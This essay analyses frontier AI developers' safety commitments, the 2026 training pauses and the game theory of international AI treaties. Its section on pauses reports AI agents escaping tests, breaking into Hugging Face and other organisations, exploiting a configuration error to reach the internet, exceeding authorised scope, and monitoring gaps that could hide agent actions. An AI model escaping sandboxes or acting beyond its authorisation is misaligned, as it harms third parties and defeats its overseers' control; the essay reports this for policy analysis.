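
The May 2025 change is more doubtful. Anthropic dropped the requirement in the month it had to meet the standard, when competition would most tempt a company to weaken its rules. But a company probably studies a rule most closely just before applying it, so the timing does not prove bad faith. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the requirements changed "somewhat when inconvenient".

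### Why Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. First, dangerous capability turned out to be hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

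The difficulty of measuring danger is a new finding that matters for scientific agreement. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince other companies and governments, but its own doubts made that evidence weak. The same doubt could equally support a stricter rule, under which a company pauses unless it can show that a model is safe. It is a reason for a weaker promise only because pausing alone puts a company at a disadvantage.

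The third reason was less new to Anthropic, which says it recognised from the start that it probably could not put the later safeguards in place alone and had hoped governments would be cooperating by then. They were not, and in the policy itself Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Competition therefore explains most of version 3.0. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, similarly told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

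Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before having to pause, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it. Anthropic acted earlier than two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had expected. In July 2024 they predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the losses.

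Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, makes a better argument for the change. He says the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because any other finding could force a ruinous slowdown. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Still, the pressure from a strict promise can bias the tests it depends on. Developers could address this by weakening the promise or by having outsiders judge the tests.

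The change damaged trust. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which discusses version 3.0, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One commenter there says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If Amodei is right that good safety practices attract recruits, Anthropic had already benefited from a promise it later withdrew.

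### When Anthropic will still wait

In version 3.0, Anthropic retained two promises to delay, both for models powerful enough to make AI progress about twice as fast as it was between 2018 and 2024. Under the first, if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic kept both promises in version 3.1, which took effect in April.

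The promise to match careful competitors suits a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do. Copying an opponent also worked better than always choosing safety in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulations. So a conditional promise may be more useful than an unconditional one that nobody expects a company to keep.

But neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, when the pressure to cut safety is greatest. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about its competitors' safety, and embedded evaluators could supply some of it.

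### How outside reviewers grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technology, has graded developers in four editions of its index. For the latest, from July 2026, seven experts in AI and its governance studied evidence collected up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Five of the nine companies also answered a questionnaire. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and gave grades from A to F, and the institute averaged the experts' grades.

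| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

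"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for keeping control of very powerful AI, along with its research and monitoring. Even the leading companies did badly in this area, although their heads are among those who warn of extinction. Reviewers found that the companies' frameworks needed more measurable limits, independent audits and clear rules about who can stop a release.

These grades are informed opinions, but they are not neutral. The Institute organised both the 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt and the October 2025 statement against superintelligence. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed the 2025 statement and whether it answered the questionnaire. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the Institute, so small differences between grades mean little.

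The index is more reliable on pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. It concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause even if competitors do not. One reviewer blames Anthropic for undermining frameworks across the industry, but OpenAI had added its exception for careless competitors ten months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Reviewers saw a common pattern of companies not having to apply their rules strictly if competitors do not. Competition is a more likely explanation for this than separate discoveries about the technology, because several companies loosened their rules and gave competitors' behavior as the condition.

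### A refusal that cost a contract

Anthropic has kept at least one costly promise. According to the Institute, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and the company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract, although other developers were seeking military work. This refusal is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always overrides a company's principles.

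Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses, but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic still had red lines, but they were narrower than a ban on military use. When journalists asked its CEO, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the model. He added that such a use would not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

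A developer that loses a contract loses money but can continue its research. The same was largely true of the ASL-3 safeguards. A long pause would delay its research, and lost time is much harder to recover than lost money if the race depends on being first. These few cases suggest that developers keep promises more readily when doing so costs them money rather than time.

### Keeping the strict promises out of the law

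California's transparency law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic supported the law but did not submit its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. Instead, shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law.

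The companies have an understandable reason for this. A law that enforces whatever a company writes can punish a careful developer for breaking a strict promise, while a careless one escapes punishment because it promised very little. Each company is therefore better off promising less in the document the law enforces.

Gallagher would rather have someone other than the companies write the standards, as in American accounting, where an expert non-profit board sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes, thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best rules, so the freedom SB 53 leaves to companies may be a strength. Anthropic's record gives him some support, since the company issued six versions of its policy in under three years and several changes fixed rules that had worked badly. An independent board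 would have to revise its standards about as often, but it would gain much less from relaxing one just before compliance became expensive.

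## What made developers slow down in 2026

Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, but later that year both it and OpenAI paused training and held back finished models. These slowdowns would be the best evidence so far that agreement can restrain rivals, if shared beliefs about the danger caused them. But a company may also slow down because it has to repair something, because politicians are threatening it, or because it loses very little by waiting.

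### Four months without Mythos

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches, a blog highly sceptical of the company. Anthropic announced the model in April but called it too dangerous for the public. An unauthorised group got access the same day.

Anthropic most likely waited because of its own judgement of the danger. No law required it to wait, and the accidents that alarmed the industry that summer had not yet come to light. But Anthropic was also far enough ahead to wait for a while and still be first. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote on X in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

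Holding back a release also delays a developer less than pausing its training. The developer loses sales, but its researchers can keep using the model and rivals can't study it. The Mythos decision is therefore good evidence that Anthropic would give up revenue for safety, but much weaker evidence that it would slow its research. OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale in September, when Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to the full hacking abilities of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

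### Pauses after agents escaped

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded with the first of two pauses in three months, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause applied to training that prepares models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

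Anthropic also slowed down that summer, after similar failures of its own. It reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning. That pause lasted several weeks.

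Both companies had reason to do this even without believing in a catastrophe. A developer whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has to worry about lawsuits and angry customers, and it can hardly carry on until it has found the fault. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down", and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

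OpenAI's second pause followed another escape. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which puts the start of the pause at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, but this is probably a mistake, because the Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, gave 20 September.

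The escape may not have been the only reason, since OpenAI had a public embarrassment to deal with as well as a technical fault. The Insider notes that OpenAI's agents had recently gone beyond their tasks on US government websites, and that reports of agents getting out of control were increasing.

OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, though OpenAI says it found no easy way for them to get there without its monitors noticing. The company fixed the flaws and barred internet access during frontier training.

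OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, a rival that wanted to hold back for as long as OpenAI did had no public announcement to tell it that training had resumed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can race in secret during such a lag. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's repairs either. Earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in its systems, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards.

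Three days before training resumed, OpenAI halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned a public release in October, but that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

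This is better evidence than either pause that shared beliefs influence developers, because OpenAI's own staff raised the alarm before any customer had used the model. But the decision was also commercial. Few businesses would pay for an agent that does things they have not authorised, and Tsoy's model predicts that the market will punish faults that customers can see, like this one.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported in September. A Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a test, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration.

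### Nine hours on 12 September

At 10 a.m. on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An hour later Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12.30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis said that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed working out. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that this may have been "the day AI changed".

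Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, because AI was helping to build its own successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage. He wanted every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to it. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous system might behave. By 2026, he believed, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

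An accident at one company helped change the stated view of another company's head. Developers might once have argued about whether agents would ever behave like this, but now they had an example to study. Scientific agreement should work this way, though in this case it took a real attack to produce it.

Developers faced pressure from their own staff. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a few days earlier, warning that AI might kill everyone, and Joe Benton left one of its safety teams the same month. Evan Hubinger, who stayed, estimated the risk at more than 10%. Alberto thinks Coxon's resignation made safety a mainstream concern and made readers more receptive to the essay.

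But the resignation probably did not cause the essay, because Fortune had reported on 2 September, before Coxon left, that Anthropic planned to say more about pacing "in the coming weeks". Anthropic explained that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July petition calling for more coordination. The petition had therefore given Anthropic's leaders a public position to act on, which is some of the clearest evidence that agreement among experts affected a company's plans.

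Politics may explain why the other three joined in so quickly. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

Endorsing the essay required little sacrifice from the three men. Altman went furthest, also saying that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start slowing down voluntarily. He wrote that if they refused, their statements would prove to be either an election-season stunt or an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning shaping the rules to their own advantage.

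Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company's draft share prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so the release did not strictly contradict him. But the endorsements had no visible effect on what Anthropic sold that month.

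### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided the next generation needed better alignment and security than it then had. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. If so, this was the only large training delay that year that did not begin with an accident at the company.

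Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was now moving well over 100, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It also set up restricted computing systems to protect model weights, reviewed its training data and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay. If the results are not good enough by January, it will extend the delay.

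Some of this work makes commercial sense. A competitor with stolen weights could use a model that Anthropic had spent a lot of money to develop, and NDTV reports that the company also wanted to protect its intellectual property. Theft is a safety problem too, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards. The work on alignment is harder to explain by commercial interest alone.

Anthropic also held back some finished models. It postponed the general release of certain frontier models until it could detect and prevent misuse more reliably, and delayed the full internal use of one to test it further and improve monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. The internal delay is more unusual because, unlike a hold on sales, it stops a company's own staff from making full use of the model to build the next one. Amodei called the delays costly, according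 to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The third measure was the 14-day wait. The Straits Times points out that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Two of Anthropic's leading models that autumn, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, came out 48 days apart. At that rate, a 14-day wait would keep each new model out of capability research for a little under a third of the time before its successor came out, and a 60-day wait would keep it out for all of that time. Anthropic could still use its older models for this research.

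### What rivals did in the meantime

| Date in 2026 | Company | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | Who could verify it | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Four months | Too dangerous for the public | Anyone could see that it was not on sale, but only Anthropic knew when it was ready | In part: OpenAI later restricted Astra's hacking abilities |
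| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | The July attack and the need for stronger safeguards | Mainly OpenAI | Anthropic also paused some training, after its own incidents |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Models reached outside systems during tests | Mainly Anthropic | OpenAI had its own pause |
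| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model got access to the internet | Mainly OpenAI; METR and Redwood had not verified its security fixes | No: Anthropic released Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour | Anyone could see that it was not on sale, but the test results were internal | No matching delay announced |
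| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | Anthropic, and evaluators if it lets them check | No: Google kept releasing models |
| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of some models and full internal use of one | Until safeguards improve | Misuse detection, testing and monitoring | Mainly Anthropic | No matching delay announced |
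| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of new frontier models in capability research | 14 days for each model | To slow recursive self-improvement | Anthropic | No matching rule announced |

No developer stopped because a rival had stopped. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause. Google released four frontier models in the weeks around the planned start of Anthropic's pretraining. OpenAI published its own essay on the same day as Amodei's and proposed shared limits for the future, but it did not match Anthropic's delay. Rivals most readily copied the use of embedded evaluators, which does not slow development.

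Even so, the two leaders lost similar amounts of time. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about three and a half weeks, though they covered different work, and it also lost the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A company gives up less by waiting when its closest rival is busy with repairs, and RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought the similar losses made Anthropic's delay less risky.

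There is little sign of commercial damage. OpenAI released Astra within a week of ending its August hold, and Anthropic had the top-ranked public model in late November. Anthropic's third quarter was weak by its own standards, with revenue growing 45% in three months to $16.8 billion. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames this on the quality of its models compared with OpenAI's, customers' dislike of several versions of Opus, and concerns about how Fable stores data, not on the summer pause.

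### Why sceptics doubt the delay

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's dates. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Outsiders also cannot check whether Anthropic follows the 14-day rule. The rule exempts safety research, Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and it has not promised to publish a record of how it used each model.

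Archimedes, another of StanislavKrym's commenters, suspected "safety-washing", in which Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that if Anthropic were using the public statement to hide that it was racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. That is a reasonable expectation, since hundreds of employees had signed the July petition, but it doesn't replace letting an evaluator see the training schedule.

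Anthropic had already told investors about the delay. In its share prospectus of 26 October, it disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft. It listed this among the risks to investors and warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. On 19 November it sold shares to the public for $81 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei described the delay in his essay as a step towards safety.

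Anthropic clearly knew how to present the same decision in two ways. But the prospectus also makes the delay easier to believe. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus. Another commenter was suspicious because the delay ends at about the time a new Congress takes office. But Anthropic disclosed the delay a week before the elections, so the results cannot have caused it, although they may have influenced when Amodei wrote about it.

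Product releases continued throughout. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. On the day of the essay, the shares rose 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise might mean investors saw no real cost in a six-week delay, but Tech Trenches warns that index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless of the delay.

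Investors had reason to expect that Anthropic would not slow down for long. Mowshowitz writes that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals otherwise. He also reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety". Wang and Soni report that Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety in a sample week in July, close to the 5% that Gan assumed for developers racing at full speed.

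Before any of these pauses, critics already suspected Anthropic of using fear to win favourable rules. Yann LeCun accused the company of this after it reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, and Sacks had made a similar accusation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Other critics want Anthropic to do far more, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety has declared that it is not a safe company.

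Amodei replies that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead "at many points". His main example from 2026 is Mythos, and he calls its six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind led OpenAI by roughly seven weeks of progress on Epoch AI's index. A company that delayed for six weeks could therefore lose first place in a close race, but it would not fall far behind.

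Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. The November delay seems to be a modest example of the first. In June, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had offered to slow down only if every rival did too. By November it was waiting without that condition, as Sacks had dared it to do.

### Why slow down but not stop

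Accidents explain the timing of the summer and September pauses, but they do not always lead to a pause. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and that Google disclosed this on 18 September after questions from the Wall Street Journal. Google does not seem to have announced a pause in training. Its accident may have been less serious than OpenAI's, or Google may have fixed the problem without pausing. Either way, a company's leaders have to decide how much an accident matters, and their beliefs about the danger affect that decision.

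Beliefs can also explain why Anthropic would delay a model for six weeks but refuse to stop alone. RogerDearnaley suggests that Anthropic might put the chance of things going well at about 80% if it builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% if somebody else does. Suppose also that Anthropic has a 50% chance of finishing first at full speed (an invented figure), and that waiting makes its AI safer but makes it less likely to finish first.

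| Anthropic's choice | Chance that it finishes first | Chance of a good outcome if it does | Overall chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Short delay | 45% | 84% | 70.8% |
| Long delay | 30% | 88% | 68.4% |
| Stop alone | 0% | – | 60% |

On these figures a short delay is slightly better than full speed, while a long delay or a halt is worse. So a company can sincerely fear AI, delay its next model by a few weeks and still refuse to stop.

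The result depends on how safe the company thinks it is. Another commenter, Afterimage, expects Amodei puts the danger below 1% if Anthropic gets there first under his leadership. If Anthropic's chance of success were 99%, even a delay that made it perfectly safe would not be worthwhile if it lowered the company's chance of winning by much more than one percentage point. A developer can agree with everyone else that the race is dangerous and still rush, because it thinks most of the danger comes from the others.

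The result also depends on how close the rivals are. Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to overtake the West during a slowdown. RogerDearnaley adds that both companies have made it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on American ones. OpenAI's own accidents had also slowed it, so Anthropic could expect to lose little ground from a short delay. If one of its rivals takes a clear lead before January, the same reasoning will favour starting on time.

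## Why governments have more options than companies under one law

When Anthropic delayed its next model, its closest rivals were other American companies, and Congress could in principle have imposed the same delay on all of them. No legislature has that power over both the United States and China. Courts can also punish a company that sabotages a competitor or breaks a contract. A government that sabotages another government or breaks an agreement with it may face retaliation, but no common authority can prevent it from doing so.

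### Ten things a government can do

A government in the AI race has at least ten options and can combine several of them.

- Race: President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks the United States cannot afford to lose its lead over China, according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*.
- Hold back alone: ChinaTalk argued in December 2026 that the United States could slow its own developers without China's agreement and probably stay ahead.
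- Sign and comply: in November 2024 the two countries agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, which The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites as a precedent. Neither has much to gain by breaking this agreement.
- Sign and cheat: the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly went on making them.
- Stay out and benefit: some countries host data centres where Chinese customers can rent advanced chips, so they can profit from American export limits without applying them. Washington moved against this trade on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
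- Copy the leader: a government can let its companies train their models on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. ChinaTalk cites a disclosure by Anthropic of about 16 million such exchanges with Chinese companies, roughly 13 million of them with MiniMax.
- Deny rivals chips: the best Nvidia chip that China can buy, even with an American licence, is the company's second-tier H200.
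- Threaten sabotage: in 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to disable any project that came close.
- Form a coalition: Amodei wants democratic countries to agree on limits among themselves, whether or not China joins. The Korea Times suggests that "middle powers" pool their resources, because they lack the computing power to build rival frontier models.
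- Trade concessions on other issues: the United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

The number of possible outcomes grows quickly with the number of players and options. Two players with two options each can produce 2 × 2 = 4 outcomes, while three players with five options each can produce 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Three governments with all ten options would have 1,000 combinations, although some are impossible because a government cannot sign a treaty alone.

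These totals exaggerate the difficulty. An agreement is stable if no government would do better by switching options while the others complied. Checking this takes two comparisons in the smallest game and only 12 in the game with 125 outcomes, because each of the three players has four alternatives. But a single alternative that is better than complying makes the agreement unstable, so every extra option is another way for it to fail.

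*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) concludes that coordinating on transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than coordinating on nuclear weapons was. Players who interact repeatedly can sustain cooperation, but only if they are patient, can see what the others do, and don't know when the interaction will end. Dasdan thinks AI development doesn't meet these conditions. His paper is a preliminary draft written with AI assistance, and its comparison with nuclear weapons depends on how severe he judges each condition to be. His basic model gives each player only two choices, so it leaves out the deals and inspections that might make cooperation worthwhile.

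### A secret project

Suppose two governments face the same payoffs as the two developers in the earlier example, after research has convinced both that one fast competitor brings a 30% risk of disaster. Each can expect 68.6 if both are careful and 45.5 if both are fast. A government that openly goes fast against a careful rival can expect 65.8, less than it would get by staying careful. If these were their only two options, governments that trusted each other could sign an agreement and keep it.

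Now suppose each government can run a secret project. The project has to be smaller than an open one to stay hidden, so assume it wins 75% of the time and brings a 10% risk of disaster. The government can then expect 90% of (75% × 100 + 25% × 40), or 76.5. That is 7.9 more than it would get by complying, so the agreement breaks down.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 68.6 |
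| Openly fast | Careful | 65.8 |
| Secretly fast | Careful | 76.5 |
| Careful | Secretly fast | 49.5 |
| Secretly fast | Secretly fast | 56 |
| Openly fast | Openly fast | 45.5 |

The figure of 56 assumes that two secret projects double the risk of disaster to 20%. Both governments would rather both be careful than both cheat, but each does better by cheating, whatever its rival does.

No regulator can fine a government for this, so the penalty has to come from the other side. Suppose a government that discovers a secret project goes fast too, which leaves both with 45.5. This threat is believable, because going fast is the better reply to a rival that is openly racing. If the chance of detection is *q*, cheating is worth

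76.5 − 31 × *q*

and complying is better when *q* is above 7.9 / 31, or about 25%. Inspectors could miss almost three secret projects in four, and the agreement would still hold.

The necessary chance of detection is higher under less convenient assumptions. It rises to 48% if detection comes so late that the cheat keeps part of its lead and can expect 60 instead of 45.5. It rises to 33% if detection is prompt but inspectors raise a false alarm one time in ten when both sides are complying, and a false alarm also ends the agreement.

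Extra options can also help make countries comply with an agreement. Suppose inspectors would catch only 20% of secret projects. Cheating then has a payoff of 70.3, which is 1.7 more than complying. But if the agreement includes a trade deal that a country loses when it is caught, complying is better as long as the deal is worth more than 8.5 to that country.

If inspectors would catch only 10% of cheats, the trade deal would have to be worth more than 48. If they would catch none, no trade deal would be large enough, because a cheat would always keep it.

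### Treaties that count computing power

Computing power is probably the easiest part of AI development to inspect, because large-scale training takes many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A research idea is easier for a government to hide because it can fit on a laptop. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* argues that technology for checking compliance could let both countries control the pace of AI development without naively trusting each other.

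Most of the treaty proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. The proposed thresholds vary widely.

| Proposal | Threshold in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ |
| Bilge | 10²³ |
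| Trager and others | 10²⁴ |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ |

The highest threshold is 10,000 times the lowest. Some proposals set further limits. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban anyone from developing them above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

National rules are closer to one another, though most are less strict. The EU puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. South Korea's rules and a Chinese framework both use a reference point of roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). Governments that already count computing power in similar ways would have one less thing to negotiate.

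Any fixed threshold gets weaker as developers learn to do more with the same chips. If they halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP will allow models that would originally have needed eight times that much. Miotti and Wasil want the countries in their proposed treaty to review the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers suggest a review every couple of months. Researchers also disagree about whether to count computation used after the main training stage. Leaving it out could give developers an easy way around the limit.

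The Machine Intelligence Research Institute favours a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research until developers could proceed without catastrophic risk. People could keep using today's AI. Because the countries do not trust one another, the coalition would track AI chips to check that nobody was training a model above the limit.

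Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty instead. Developers could go above the threshold, but only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine each model and the developer's security and decision-making. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

When experts disagree about the danger, a conditional treaty should be easier for governments to sign than a halt. A government that thinks the risk is small expects its developers to pass the audits, so it gives up little by joining. Under a halt, the same government would have to give up progress that it considers safe.

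The treaty relies on tests that cannot yet show whether a model is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify this. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model might answer biology questions well but be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. So two governments could look at the same results and disagree about whether to pause.

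Miotti and Wasil would make developers show that their models are safe, so unclear cases would lead to a pause. This rule is more cautious, but it would make the conditional treaty much more like a halt to development, and governments that wanted to keep going would have less reason to sign.

### If only American developers slowed down

The United States might not need a treaty if its developers could slow down alone and stay ahead. ChinaTalk puts the best Chinese models six to seven months behind the American ones, but estimates they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. Drafting includes distillation, theft, reading published research, and buying training data a few months after American companies did, at a much lower price.

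The estimate comes mainly from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculates that this advantage should give the American developers a lead of about 13 months, based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past. It then estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI has observed, which gives the estimate some support.

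ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. One would restrict what developers use, such as computing power or AI that does AI research. This would probably reduce the United States' lead considerably but not eliminate it, because each improvement in AI takes several times as much computing power as the last. A company that gives up half its computers therefore falls behind by much less than half.

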